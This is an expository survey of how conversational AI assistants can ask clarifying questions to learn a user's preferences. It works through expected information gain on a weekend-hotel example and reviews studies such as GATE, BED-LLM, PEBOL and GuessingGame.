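# Preference elicitation by conversational agents: asking questions to learn what a user wants

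## What the assistant is trying to find out

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking questions or offering choices. Decision analysts and designers of recommender systems have practised it for decades. Conversational agents, the AI assistants that people instruct in ordinary language, now face the same task, because a request usually leaves out much of what the user cares about. To fill in the rest, the assistant can guess, infer it from the user's past behaviour, or ask a clarifying question before acting.

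Two users can ask the same question and need quite different answers. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who ask an assistant for the best way to treat lower back pain. One is a physical therapist who wants anatomical detail and evidence-based protocols, and the other is a patient with no medical background who wants simple guidance in plain language. Neither is likely to mention this when asking, so the assistant can't tell them apart from the question alone. Writing for the average user does not help much, since an answer halfway between the two may disappoint both.

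### Why requests leave things out

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt as underspecified when it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent responses remain possible. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that research on communication treats underspecification as a common feature of human language.

A complete request would be useless. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) compares it to the map in a Jorge Luis Borges story that grew as large as the empire it showed. A prompt that fixed every object, shadow and texture in a picture might need as much detail as the pixels themselves. A good request therefore leaves most details out, but it causes problems if it leaves out the wrong ones. In the paper's example, a user wants an image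 of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what kind of wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more, but the assistant doesn't know about the catalogue.

People also expect a language model to fill gaps with common sense, and it often does. Yang and colleagues tested three models from 2024 and early 2025 on 60 requirements covering code explanation, travel advice and product descriptions. In 41.1% of cases, the model met a requirement in more than 98% of its outputs even though the prompt left it out. The share was 70.7% for format requirements and 22.9% for those that apply only in particular circumstances, such as a warning about the weather. Current models are much stronger and probably guess more of these. But Yang and colleagues chose requirements that many developers would plausibly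 share. Getting better at guessing what most people want helps little with the back-pain question, because the two users want opposite things.

Users sometimes leave out preferences because they can't yet state them. *AcCoRD* (2026), a set of tests for how well agents work with users, allows for preferences that a user withholds, has only half formed, or discovers only through the interaction.

### Missing facts and missing preferences

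Suppose a user types "find me a hotel for the weekend". The assistant does not know which city the user means, or whether the user would rather be somewhere quiet or somewhere central. The city is a missing fact about the task that does not depend on the user's tastes, whereas the choice between quiet and central is a missing preference about which of several workable results the user would rather have.

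An assistant can do nothing useful until it knows the city, but it may be able to look that up if it has access to the user's calendar or train booking. A missing preference is easier to overlook because the assistant can still book a good room.

Some evidence on how often each kind of gap occurs comes from Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*. They studied deep research agents, which search over many steps and then write a long report. Three junior researchers used such an agent for two weeks. Wen and colleagues took the questions that the researchers reworded after seeing an answer, and compared the first wording with the last. In 176 of 203 pairs the last version contained information that the first had lacked. Of those 176 first versions:

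- 45% lacked scope, such as a time period, a place or a population
- 37% lacked a precise technical term
- 33% lacked a preference, such as criteria for judging the options or a format for the answer.

Some lacked more than one. Scope and terminology are mostly matters of fact, but this classification is loose, since a limit to the last five years may just reflect what the user finds interesting. The sample was only three people in technical fields, so the exact shares may not hold for other users.

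Wen and colleagues then removed each kind of information from ready-made research questions and gave both versions to three agents. Removing the scope or blurring the technical terms lowered scores substantially for most agents. Removing preferences lowered them less, and often not by a statistically significant amount. This is weak evidence that preferences matter little, because only 150 of the test questions had a preference to remove, against 477 with a scope. The preferences were also things like "provide a detailed comparison", which an agent writing a long report might well do unprompted. Citation accuracy did not change significantly, so a user could receive a well-sourced report on a slightly different question from the one they had in mind. The agents mostly showed no sign of noticing that information was missing. Wen and colleagues want agents to distinguish questions that more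 searching can answer from those that only the user can answer.

A fact about a user can also be a clue to a preference. "I'm bringing my three-year-old" narrows the choice of hotels considerably, and a user who is a physical therapist may well want anatomical detail. These clues are not conclusive, because the same person can want different things in different situations. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) describes a user called Alice who asks the same medical question on two occasions. She wants technical vocabulary when she is studying for an exam, but plain words when she is having the emergency herself.

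### Profiles, beliefs and questions

A preference is what a user wants for one feature of the result, such as the amount of jargon in an explanation. A preference profile lists the features a user cares about in a task and what they want for each. Li, Bose and colleagues write the profile as a set of triples (θ, v, w), where θ is an attribute, v is the value the user prefers for it, and w is a weight for how much it matters relative to the others. The weights add up to 1. Two patients may both have empathy and jargon as relevant attributes but differ in their values and weights. One puts reassurance first and wants plain language, while the other wants medical terminology and has no preference about tone.

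Even deciding which attributes belong on the list requires judgement. Li, Bose and colleagues asked three people to mark the relevant attributes in 20 scenarios. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.463 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Bose and colleagues use a simpler profile without weights, in which a user can be indifferent to any criterion. In their test data, each user cares about two to four of the 20 to 30 criteria for each task. A language model helped create these users, so the figure reflects the test's design more than real people's preferences. If real profiles are similarly sparse, most randomly chosen questions will be about criteria the user does not care about.

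A hidden preference affects how good an answer is for the user, but the user has not told the system about it. It need not be secret, since the user may have thought it obvious or forgotten to mention it. A constructed preference is one that forms only while the user is answering questions or looking at options.

The assistant cannot see the user's profile, so it has to work with a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible profile. The belief is called the prior before an answer and the posterior after it. Bose and colleagues describe the exchange as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for making a series of decisions when part of the situation is hidden. The profile is the hidden part, the questions are the actions, and the replies are the observations. One reply can change the belief about features that haven't come up. For example, people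 who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. An ordinary chatbot keeps no explicit table of probabilities, so any estimate it has of the user is implicit. Pranav M R and colleagues treat the assistant this way.

An open question lets users answer in their own words. A closed question comes with a fixed set of answer options, such as yes and no. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had the language model GPT-4 ask people about their reading tastes in both ways. For example, it asked an open question about which hobbies they enjoy and why, and a closed question about whether they enjoy articles on health and wellness. The paper also mentions a user who likes reading about tennis, and who might follow the professional circuit or want a better serve. A closed question with those two options would quickly show which interest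 the user has, but an open question might reveal one that neither option covers, such as tennis satire.

### Effort against match

Every question costs the user time and thought, so learning the complete profile cannot be the aim in itself. Li, Tamkin and colleagues express the aim as a sum to make as small as possible, on average over users:

α · C(s) + β · A(f, f̂)

Here s is everything the user supplied, whether answers, examples or a written description, and C(s) is what it cost the user in time and mental effort. The function f stands for the user's own choices and f̂ for the choices the system predicts from s. A measures how far apart the two are, for example as the average gap over a set of test cases. The numbers α and β set how heavily effort counts against mismatch. (Li, Tamkin and colleagues label the second term "alignment", which is confusing, because in this formula a larger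 A is worse.)

The standard is therefore what the user would have chosen. In the reading-tastes experiment, people spent up to five minutes with the system and then judged articles it had not asked about, and the researchers checked how well the system predicted those judgements. They also asked people separately how mentally demanding the process was. Giving everyone the same time limit let the researchers compare methods without fixing α and β. An assistant in everyday use can't avoid putting a value on the user's time, and the right value surely differs between picking a restaurant for tonight and planning a house.

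In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002), Boutilier had described much the same balance between the quality of a decision and the time and effort of asking questions. He added that some parts of a person's preferences affect the decision more than others. If every hotel in town is quiet, asking about noise won't help the assistant choose one, even though the answer would teach it something about the user. So a question's expected information gain, the amount by which it is expected to reduce uncertainty, can differ from its usefulness to the user. It is also hard to determine what the user would have chosen, because stated preferences (what people say they want) and revealed preferences (what their choices suggest) often differ.

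### From utility interviews to language models

The older methods come from decision analysis, in which an analyst interviewed someone facing a hard choice. In 1976 Keeney and Raiffa, in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, described how a confused decision maker could examine their own feelings about trade-offs between objectives that share no common measure. The interview produced a utility function, a formula that scores each possible outcome by how much the person wants it. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, called this step the weakest link in decision analysis, and wanted formulas that needed as few questions as possible. One of his cases was a nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and had to weigh shortages against blood going out of date. Another was Mexico's Director of Airports, who had to consider six factors, from cost to noise,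 in planning the airports around Mexico City. In a typical question, and a strange one, from Keeney and Sicherman (1975), *An Interactive Computer Program for Assessing and Analyzing Preferences Concerning Multiple Objectives*, the person chooses between a gamble and a certain outcome. The gamble gives the best result on every objective with probability p, and otherwise the worst on every objective. The certain outcome is the best result on one objective and the worst on all the rest. The person names the p at which they would not mind which they got, and that number becomes the weight of the one objective. Solving the equations by hand was tedious, so Keeney and Sicherman wrote a program to help. According to the preface to the 1993 edition of *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, such programs were by then a great help to analysts, and the theory of 1976 was still the most relevant available.

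Recommender systems helped far more people with much smaller decisions, and people would not sit through an interview about lotteries to choose a film. These systems traditionally learned from records such as ratings, but later ones held conversations. *Beyond expert users* (2026) recounts that researchers repeatedly found users could not simply answer questions about the features in a catalogue, though some features were easier than others. A person buying a camera may know that she wants to photograph birds but have no view on focal lengths. Language models made it possible to ask about more than a prepared list of features or a fixed pool of examples, though a system still has to choose what to ask. In experiments by Li, Tamkin and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote its own questions in ordinary words and used whatever people typed back, on topics ranging from which articles a person would like to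 read to when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread.

### The weekend hotel

Go back to the user who wants a hotel for the weekend, and suppose the assistant now knows the city and the dates but nothing more. One priority decides whether a hotel is right for this user. The assistant's prior is:

| The user's priority | Probability |
|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.4 |
| Central location | 0.3 |
| Low price | 0.2 |
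| Facilities for a child | 0.1 |

The assistant will recommend a single hotel, and each hotel on its list suits exactly one of the four priorities. A hotel that matches the user's priority scores 1 and any other hotel scores 0.

This example reduces a preference profile to a single entry. Real hotels can be both quiet and cheap, and most travellers care about several things at once. The probabilities are invented, but a booking service could estimate similar ones from earlier guests' choices.

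## Choosing which question to ask

An assistant needs a way to compare questions before it hears the answers. The usual measure is expected information gain, which the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 for judging experiments. The same mathematics applies here because asking a user a question is a small experiment.

### Measuring what an answer would teach

The first step is to measure how uncertain the assistant is now. The entropy of a belief is

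H = −Σ p(u) log₂ p(u)

where u stands for each possible user in turn and p(u) is the probability of that user. The logarithm converts a probability into bits. A possibility with probability 1/2 counts as 1 bit and one with probability 1/4 as 2 bits, and entropy is the average over all the possibilities. It is zero when the assistant is certain. In the hotel example the possible users differ only in their main priority, so the entropy is

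0.4 × 1.32 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.85 bits

Four equally likely priorities would give exactly 2 bits, so knowing what guests usually want has saved the assistant only 0.15.

Now suppose the assistant asks, "Is quiet what matters most?" Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each user after an answer a:

p(u | a) = p(a | u) p(u) / p(a)

Here p(a | u) is the probability that user u would give answer a, and p(a) is the overall probability of that answer. If everyone answers correctly, a "yes" has probability 0.4 and leaves no uncertainty. A "no" has probability 0.6. It rules out quiet and raises the other probabilities to 0.5 for a central location, 0.33 for a low price and 0.17 for a child's facilities, which leaves an entropy of 1.46 bits. The expected remaining entropy is therefore 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1.46 = 0.88 bits, and the question's expected information gain is 1.85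 − 0.88 = 0.97 bits.

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Bits left after "yes" | Bits left after "no" | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is quiet what matters most? | 0.4 | 0 | 1.46 | 0.97 |
| Is it either quiet or facilities for a child? | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Is it facilities for a child? | 0.1 | 0 | 1.53 | 0.47 |

If answers are error-free, the information gain from a yes-or-no question depends only on the chance of a "yes". It peaks at 1 bit when the two answers are equally likely, which is why good 20 Questions players try to cut the possibilities in half. More information does not always lead to a better recommendation. The first two questions in the table both raise the chance of choosing the right hotel from 0.4 to 0.7, so they have the same value of information.

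### Wrong answers

People misread questions, press the wrong button or answer carelessly. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong. A "yes" to the quiet question then raises the probability that the user cares most about quiet to 0.86 instead of 1, because some people who say "yes" care more about something else.

An equivalent form of the formula makes the effect on information gain easier to see:

expected gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | u)

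The first term is how unpredictable the answer is now, and the second is how unpredictable it would still be if the assistant knew the user's full profile. The second term is zero when users make no mistakes. When they answer one question in ten wrongly, it is 0.47 bits, so the question that splits the probability in half yields 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits and the quiet question yields 0.51.

Wrong answers matter more than the small differences in the table. "Is it either quiet or facilities for a child?" is an odd question, and people may well have trouble answering it. If they answered it wrongly one time in ten, but the plain question about quiet only one time in twenty, the plain question would yield 0.69 bits of information and the odd one 0.53. A question that is easy to answer can therefore be more informative than one that divides the possibilities more evenly.

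### Unpredictable answers

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) show in *BED-LLM* why the question whose answer is hardest to predict can be a poor one to ask. Suppose an assistant is trying to learn someone's taste in films and asks for their favourite flavour of ice cream. The answer is very hard to predict, but it would be just as hard to predict with perfect knowledge of their taste in films. The two terms in the formula therefore cancel, and the expected gain is zero.

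Another of their examples is a game of guessing a famous person. In their illustrative figures, the answer to "Is this person European?" has 0.97 bits of uncertainty, and 0.17 would remain if the player knew who the person was, so the gain is 0.80. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal to death metal?" is nearly as uncertain, at 0.89 bits. But knowing that the person is, say, Barack Obama barely helps to predict the answer, so 0.88 bits would remain and the gain is 0.01.

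Expected information gain helps only if the designer has decided what the assistant is trying to learn. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (De Lima and Yang, 2026) compares asking a job candidate whether they are willing to relocate with asking whether they prefer coffee to tea. Either answer can provide one bit of information. If the profile the assistant is trying to learn includes drink preferences, the two questions have the same expected information gain, although only the one about relocation is much use to a recruiter.

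### Early systems, 2023 and 2024

To use these formulas, a system needs candidate questions, a list of possible users, and the probability that each user would give each answer. Language models can supply all three. The first systems to try this used models that are now long out of date, so their scores don't reflect current performance, but their designs are still instructive.

Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023), in *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, had GPT-4 work out which of ten similar products a shopper wanted, such as ten HDMI cables. Each round went as follows:

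1. GPT-4 read the product descriptions and the conversation so far, and proposed eight yes-or-no questions.
2. For each question and each product, GPT-4 judged whether a given answer was consistent with the description, scoring it 1 or 0.
3. The program calculated the average entropy that each question would leave, and asked the one that left least.
4. After the reply, products that did not fit it dropped out.

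They ran 150 of these tasks, with another copy of GPT-4 playing the shopper. From the second question onwards, the method found the right product more often than either plain GPT-4 or GPT-4 prompted to think before asking. It did better after three questions than the other two did after four. Identifying one of ten equally likely products takes 3.32 bits of information, so even perfect yes-or-no questions can't always find the right one in three. However, the test was favorable to the method because the wanted product was always on the list and the shopper's answers came from the same model that judged whether answers were consistent.

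Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, gave the language model less to do. In their system, OPEN, GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter, such as whether a news article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. A conventional statistical model does the rest. It assumes that each person has a weight for each feature, and that the chance of preferring article A to article B is

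σ(θ · φ(A) − θ · φ(B))

where φ(A) records the features of A, θ is the person's list of weights, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The program keeps a large sample of possible θ's, which Handa and colleagues call personas. It looks through all the comparisons it could make between two pairs of features, and picks the one with the highest expected information gain. GPT-4 then puts the comparison into ordinary words and invents an example article for each side. If the user picks A, personas that would have picked A gain weight.

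Handa and colleagues tested this on about 40 people for each version of the system. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then chose one *New York Times* article from each of 15 pairs. The full system's predictions of these choices improved more, and sooner, than those of the alternatives. Part of the advantage came from the questions and part from the statistical model, which predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did from the same questions and answers. The wording also mattered, since predictions were significantly worse when participants had to interpret the raw lists of features themselves, and one participant reported being "thoroughly confused".

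*Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin, Korikov and colleagues, 2024) argues that a recommender needs to find the items a user would like best, and can waste questions learning about items the user would never choose. Its system, PEBOL, therefore does not calculate information gain. PEBOL keeps a separate belief about how much the user would like each item, on a scale from 0 to 1. The belief is a Beta distribution, a curve with two parameters α and β whose average is α / (α + β). Both start at 1. After each exchange, a small language model estimates the probability w that an item fits the preference the user has just expressed, and the program adds w to α and 1 − w to β. Suppose a user says they want a children's film. If w is 0.9 for *The Lion King*, its average rises from 0.5 to 0.63, and if w is 0.1 for *Titanic*,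 its average falls from 0.5 to 0.37.

PEBOL chooses its next question by picking an item and having a language model write a question based on the item's description. It can pick the item by Thompson sampling, which draws a random value from each item's curve and takes the item with the highest draw. This usually selects items that already look good, but sometimes selects one the system knows little about. Austin and colleagues also show a hand-picked conversation in which plain GPT-3.5 lacked this balance. After a positive reply, it pursued the same theme and then asked the same question twice in a row.

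Each system scored 1 if the right item came first in its list of ten recommendations, 1/2 if it came second, 1/3 if third and so on, and 0 if it was missing. After ten questions to simulated users, PEBOL averaged up to 0.27, compared with 0.17 for the better of plain GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro.

### BED-LLM

BED-LLM, from 2025, returned to information gain but removed two restrictions of the 2023 shopping system. It does not need a list of the possible answers in advance or assume that a user would always reply in the same way to the same question.

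At each turn, a language model proposes a varied batch of hypotheses about the user. The program discards any hypothesis under which the model gives any earlier reply a probability below 20%. This check is necessary because the model's proposals can contradict earlier replies. In one game, GPT-4o-mini proposed Rosa Parks and Angela Davis after a reply had established that the person was male. The remaining hypotheses receive equal probability. The model then writes candidate questions, and the program reads off the probability the model gives each possible reply to each question under each hypothesis. From these probabilities, it calculates each question's expected gain and asks the question with the highest.

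The calculation uses the second form of the formula, which needs the entropy of replies rather than of profiles. A language model can give a sensible probability to each of the few possible replies, but a profile may be a whole paragraph, and the probability the model gives to that particular paragraph is a poor guide to how likely that kind of person is. A version that measured uncertainty over hypotheses instead did worse, and took 41 hours over a set of games that BED-LLM finished in two and a half.

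Choudhury and colleagues tested BED-LLM mainly on 20 Questions, using six language models and three sets of 100 things to guess. On average it won 37.4 percentage points more games than the same model with a plain prompt, and in none of the 18 combinations did it win fewer. The figures for GPT-4o show which parts of the method mattered:

| Version, using GPT-4o | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
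| Plain prompt | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Model reasons before asking | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| Full BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| Picks the least predictable answer | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| Model picks from the candidate questions itself | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| No check against earlier replies | 25% | 52% | 19% |

Without the check, the method could do worse than a plain prompt. Reasoning before each question closed between a third and a half of the gap. Current models reason far better than GPT-4o, so the explicit calculation may help them less.

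Choudhury and colleagues also tested BED-LLM on film recommendation, which is closer to preference elicitation than 20 Questions but harder to score, because tastes have no single right answer. They took 200 people's film ratings from MovieLens and had a language model turn each person's ratings into a paragraph describing their taste. A simulated user based on this description answered five multiple-choice questions, then rated ten recommended films from 1 to 5. BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those of a plain prompt, though by a smaller margin than in 20 Questions. Choosing the question whose answer was least predictable did not improve on the plain prompt, as the ice cream example would suggest. BED-LLM's advantage was clearest when the questioner and the simulated user were different kinds of model, which is encouraging because real users don't share a model's habits either.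 However, the study did not have real users answer the questions or rate the recommendations.

### Looking more than one question ahead

All of these methods choose the best next question without considering what they might ask after it. Boutilier had argued in 2002 that elicitation should be a problem of planning. In his formulation, the hidden state is the user's utility function, which stays the same throughout. At each step the system can recommend something, which ends the conversation, or ask a question at a cost c(q). Answers may be wrong with known probabilities. The value V of a belief b is the larger of two quantities, the expected score of the best recommendation now and the value of the best question:

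max over q of [ −c(q) + γ Σ p(a | q) V(bₐ) ]

Here bₐ is the belief after answer a, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for slightly less. V appears on both sides because the value of asking now depends on what the system could do next, including asking again.

In the hotel example, suppose answers are always correct and the assistant keeps asking until it is certain. Then it is better to ask first whether quiet matters most than to start with the question that splits the probability in half, even though the quiet question has slightly less expected information gain. With the quiet question first, 40% of users need only that question, another 30% need a second question about a central location, and the remaining 30% need a third, for an average of 1.9 questions. With the even split first, every user needs exactly two. If the assistant must stop after two questions, however,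 the even split is better because it always finds the right hotel, while starting with the quiet question does so only 90% of the time.

Looking only one step ahead can also stop a system from asking anything. Suppose an all-round hotel scores 0.85 with every guest, and the assistant is considering the even split. The best specialised hotel has an expected score of 0.8 after a "yes" and 0.6 after a "no". The assistant would recommend the all-round hotel either way, so the question seems worthless on its own, but it would lead to a perfect match if a second question followed. Boutilier warned that a system which judges each question only by its immediate effect on the decision will never ask the first question in such a sequence.

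Full planning takes a lot of computation. There are infinitely many possible utility functions, so Boutilier could not use the standard exact methods. He proposed approximating V in advance so that the system could respond quickly once the conversation began. A language model can ask any question that words can express, which makes the search even larger. Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that BED-LLM looks only one question ahead and say that planning to the end would usually take too much computation.

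### Moving the cost into training

Calculating even one step ahead is slow. With the model Qwen2.5-72B, BED-LLM took almost two and a half hours for its 100 animal games, while a plain prompt took 26 minutes. One solution is to do the calculation during training, so that the model learns to ask good questions directly. Researchers call this amortisation.

In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 to play 20 Questions. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Each question earned its expected information gain, calculated much as in BED-LLM. The model also earned 5 points for a correct guess and lost 1 for any other question. These points were counted over three questions, so training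 looked a little further ahead than BED-LLM does. They left out the information reward for the first half of training because the model had rarely made a guess.

On animals and plants it had not seen before, the 7-billion-parameter model won more than twice as many games as it had before training. It ran 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM and did better on animals. The larger model, which was stronger to begin with, improved by only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. In a medical test where the model had to question a patient before choosing a diagnosis, accuracy rose only slightly, from 46.7% to 47.6% for the smaller model and from 54.1% to 54.2% for the larger. The study did not test preferences. It also casts some doubt on BED-LLM, because Hartmann and colleagues' own version of the method did worse than a plain prompt with the larger model on animals, which never happened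 in the original experiments. The difference may come from the model or from details of the code, but BED-LLM seems less robust than the first results implied.

Another approach measures uncertainty through disagreement between models. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) gave the same request to five language models, grouped their answers by meaning, and calculated the entropy of the groups. It then generated three clarifying questions, simulated a reply to each, had the five models answer again, and chose the question that brought their answers closest together. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on examples chosen in this way learned to ask such questions without using the other five.

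To test whether CLAIM's selection step mattered, a second model was trained on questions chosen without it. On one test, 43.05% of this model's questions asked about the right missing detail, compared with 55.17% for the model trained with selection. The gap was wider on two other tests. However, CLAIM simulates only one reply to each question, so it measures the effect of that reply rather than an average over what different users might say. Disagreement between models is also an imperfect guide to hidden preferences. Five models might all give the same middling advice on back pain, even though a physical therapist and a patient want different things.

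### Letting the model judge

A simpler option is to let the language model decide what is worth asking about. The choice of model then matters, as De Lima and Yang found in October 2026. They gave 11 open-weight models (3 to 72 billion parameters) short arguments on controversial topics and asked whether each argument was worth pursuing for a given purpose. Agreement between the models was low to moderate, with most pairwise correlations between 0.2 and 0.6, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

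These differences add up over a long conversation. De Lima and Yang simulated 100-step interviews in which a model repeatedly chose which of seven possible views to ask about. Given the same instructions, one model covered 23 topics on average and another covered 45. Random choice covered 33. Two assistants might therefore interview the same user quite differently.

The models also had to be told not to repeat themselves. When the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was told that repeated information was less valuable, its average score for views very similar to ones already confirmed was 0.26, compared with 0.82 when it could not see the earlier conversation. With a neutral prompt, seeing the conversation made almost no difference. Several smaller models kept choosing repeats even with the instruction. De Lima and Yang left out the wording of questions and decided the replies at random, so their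 study shows what models prefer to pursue, but not whether the models would learn more about a real person.

### When the probabilities are wrong

The formula for information gain is exact, but it uses probabilities from a language model, and these may be poor. When Choudhury and colleagues drew 200 guesses from a model partway through a game about famous people, most were the same few names, such as Vincent van Gogh. A system that relied on these guesses would waste questions distinguishing between a handful of people.

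BED-LLM avoids the problem by giving every surviving hypothesis the same probability, but this ignores which hypotheses are more common. In the hotel example, equal probabilities would make "Is it either quiet or a central location?" appear to yield a full bit, the most a yes-or-no question can. With the actual probabilities, a "yes" has a 70% chance and the question yields modestly less, 0.88 bits.

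Misjudging how reliable the answers are can do more damage. Someone who answers one question in ten wrongly has a 41% chance of making at least one mistake over five questions. If the system treats every answer as certain, a single mistake permanently rules out the true profile. BED-LLM's 20% threshold is less strict, but it still discards the true profile if the model assigns a probability near zero to that answer from someone with that profile. If the system's belief allows for mistakes, as Boutilier's does, later answers can correct the error.

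### When the true answer is not on the list

A more serious problem arises when none of the system's hypotheses is right. Suppose the hotel guest cares most about bringing a dog, which is not among the hypotheses. The assistant asks in turn whether quiet, a central location or a low price matters most, and the guest truthfully says "no" each time. If the assistant assumes that answers are always correct, it becomes certain that the guest wants facilities for a child, the only hypothesis left. Its entropy falls from 1.85 bits to zero even though the conclusion is wrong. Allowing for one wrong answer in ten would lower the probability of a child's facilities to 0.5, but bringing a dog would still have a probability of zero.

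Entropy can't reveal this error, because it measures only how the probability is spread over the possibilities on the list. One remedy is to reserve some probability for "something else", so that a run of "no" answers raises that probability and prompts the assistant to ask an open question. BED-LLM partly addresses this problem by generating new hypotheses at every turn and always including "none of the above" among the five answer options for its film questions. But it can still consider only the kinds of user that its language model proposes. OPEN is more restricted, because it fixes its ten features before the first question and can't add another, even if the user cares about something else.

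## Choosing between open questions, yes-or-no questions and examples to judge

One open question might well have uncovered the dog. But open questions take more effort to answer, and some people don't know what to say to them, so an assistant has to choose a kind of question as well as a topic. For the weekend hotel, the main kinds look like this:

| Kind of question | Hotel example |
|---|---|
| Open | What would make this a good weekend for you? |
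| Yes-or-no | Is quiet what matters most? |
| Example to accept or reject | Would you stay at the Mill House, a small inn half an hour's walk from the centre? |
| About an attribute | How far from the centre would you be willing to stay? |
| About use | What are you planning to do while you're there? |

These kinds of question overlap because every question has both a subject and a form. The subject may be an attribute of the hotel, a particular hotel or the user's plans, and the form may let the user reply freely or pick an answer. For example, "Is quiet what matters most?" is a yes-or-no question about an attribute. Some experiments vary subject and form together, which makes it hard to tell which one caused the result. The table is also far from complete, since *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) describes a system with twelve techniques for finding out what a user wants.

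### The GATE experiments

The reading-tastes experiment comes from the founding study for language models, by Li, Tamkin and colleagues. They released a first version in 2023 and published the final one in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. In their approach, called generative active task elicitation (GATE), a language model writes its own questions and adapts them to the replies.

They recruited 388 people and gave each person one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Each person spent up to five minutes on one of these methods:

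- answering open questions written by GPT-4
- answering yes-or-no questions written by GPT-4
- judging examples that GPT-4 made up, such as an article on fusion cuisine
- writing a description of their preferences, with no questions to help
- judging real articles drawn at random from a large collection
- judging real articles drawn in turn from 15 groups, to cover a range of topics.

The last two were available only for articles. Each combination of method and subject had between 19 and 31 people.

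Afterwards everyone judged a set of 16 articles, 28 situations involving bread or 54 email addresses. GPT-4 read what the person had written and estimated the probability that they would say "yes" to each case. Its score was the probability it had given to the person's real answer, so an estimate of 0.8 scored 0.8 if the person said "yes" and 0.2 if they said "no". People disagreed enough to make this a fair test, as their answers to a typical case had an entropy of 0.77 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split.

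To reward methods that learned quickly, Li and colleagues plotted how far the score had risen after each minute and measured the area under the curve. If two methods both end up 0.1 above the starting level, but one gets there in the first minute and the other in the fifth, the faster one has a much larger area.

In the 2023 version, Li and colleagues reported that yes-or-no questions beat user-written descriptions on all three subjects, although they had too few participants to test this properly for the bread question. The final version omits that claim and emphasises open questions, which significantly outperformed the written descriptions for articles and email addresses and roughly matched them for bread. Open questions did best for articles, where they also beat both methods in which users judged real articles. The email result is less impressive because the written descriptions there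 made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than no information at all.

When Li and colleagues compared only the scores at the end of the five minutes, fewer of the differences between methods were significant. They concluded that GPT-4's questions yielded most of their information early and little after that. This suits an assistant, since few users will answer questions for five minutes before getting a hotel.

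People generally found answering GPT-4's questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less so. Yes-or-no questions and examples to judge were the easiest. People who wrote descriptions overestimated how much they had covered. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their coverage of their reading tastes at 5.3 on average before seeing the test articles and 3.9 afterwards.

Participants in GATE could type anything in reply, even to a yes-or-no question. When GPT-4 asked one person whether they were interested in politics and current events, the person answered that they try to avoid politics but sometimes like to read political articles. Yes and no buttons would have lost that qualification. GATE therefore shows that yes-or-no wording works well when people can add to their answer, but it is weaker evidence for questions that accept only a yes or no.

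The model asking the questions also mattered. Li and colleagues told both GPT-4 and Mixtral, an open-weight model, to cover many topics and keep each question short. Mixtral performed about as well overall but tended to get stuck on one topic. One person mentioned loving post-apocalyptic fiction, and Mixtral was still asking about it more than ten turns later. When the person asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked whether they had read about running as preparation for an emergency.

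### How much more an open question can learn

GATE assigned each person a kind of question, so it could not show which kind a model would choose for itself. Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025), in *GuessingGame*, let the model choose. One language model had up to 50 questions to identify an everyday object, such as an abacus, and a second model that knew the object answered. They played 858 games under each set of rules, one for each object. With LLaMA-3.3 70B asking, the results were:

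| Rule | Games won | Average questions in games won |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind of question | 39.4% | 23.3 |
| Yes-or-no questions only | 32.1% | 25.0 |
| No two questions of the same type in a row | 80.0% | 12.6 |
| Open questions only, apart from guesses | 97.4% | 8.3 |

The first two rows are close because, when the model could ask any type of question, only 5.9% of its questions were open.

Open questions have an advantage in this game. "What material is it made of?" gets a useful reply whatever the object is, while "Is it metal?" reveals little if the answer is "no". A yes-or-no question yields at most one bit of information, and identifying one of 858 equally likely objects takes 9.7 bits, so any strategy that uses only yes-or-no questions must average at least 9.7 questions. With open questions, LLaMA needed 8.3, even without a list of the possible objects.

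But some of the improvement probably came from asking more varied questions. Without the rule against repeating a question type (attribute, function, location, category or direct guess), the model tended to work through lists, asking whether the object was made in Ohio, then New York, then Germany. The rule more than doubled its wins while still allowing yes-or-no questions. Hutson and colleagues also had another model estimate how far each reply shifted the probabilities of properties such as "metal" or "kitchen appliance". By this measure, open questions were about a quarter of a standard deviation more informative than closed ones, a modest gap compared with the rise from 39% to 97% of games won.

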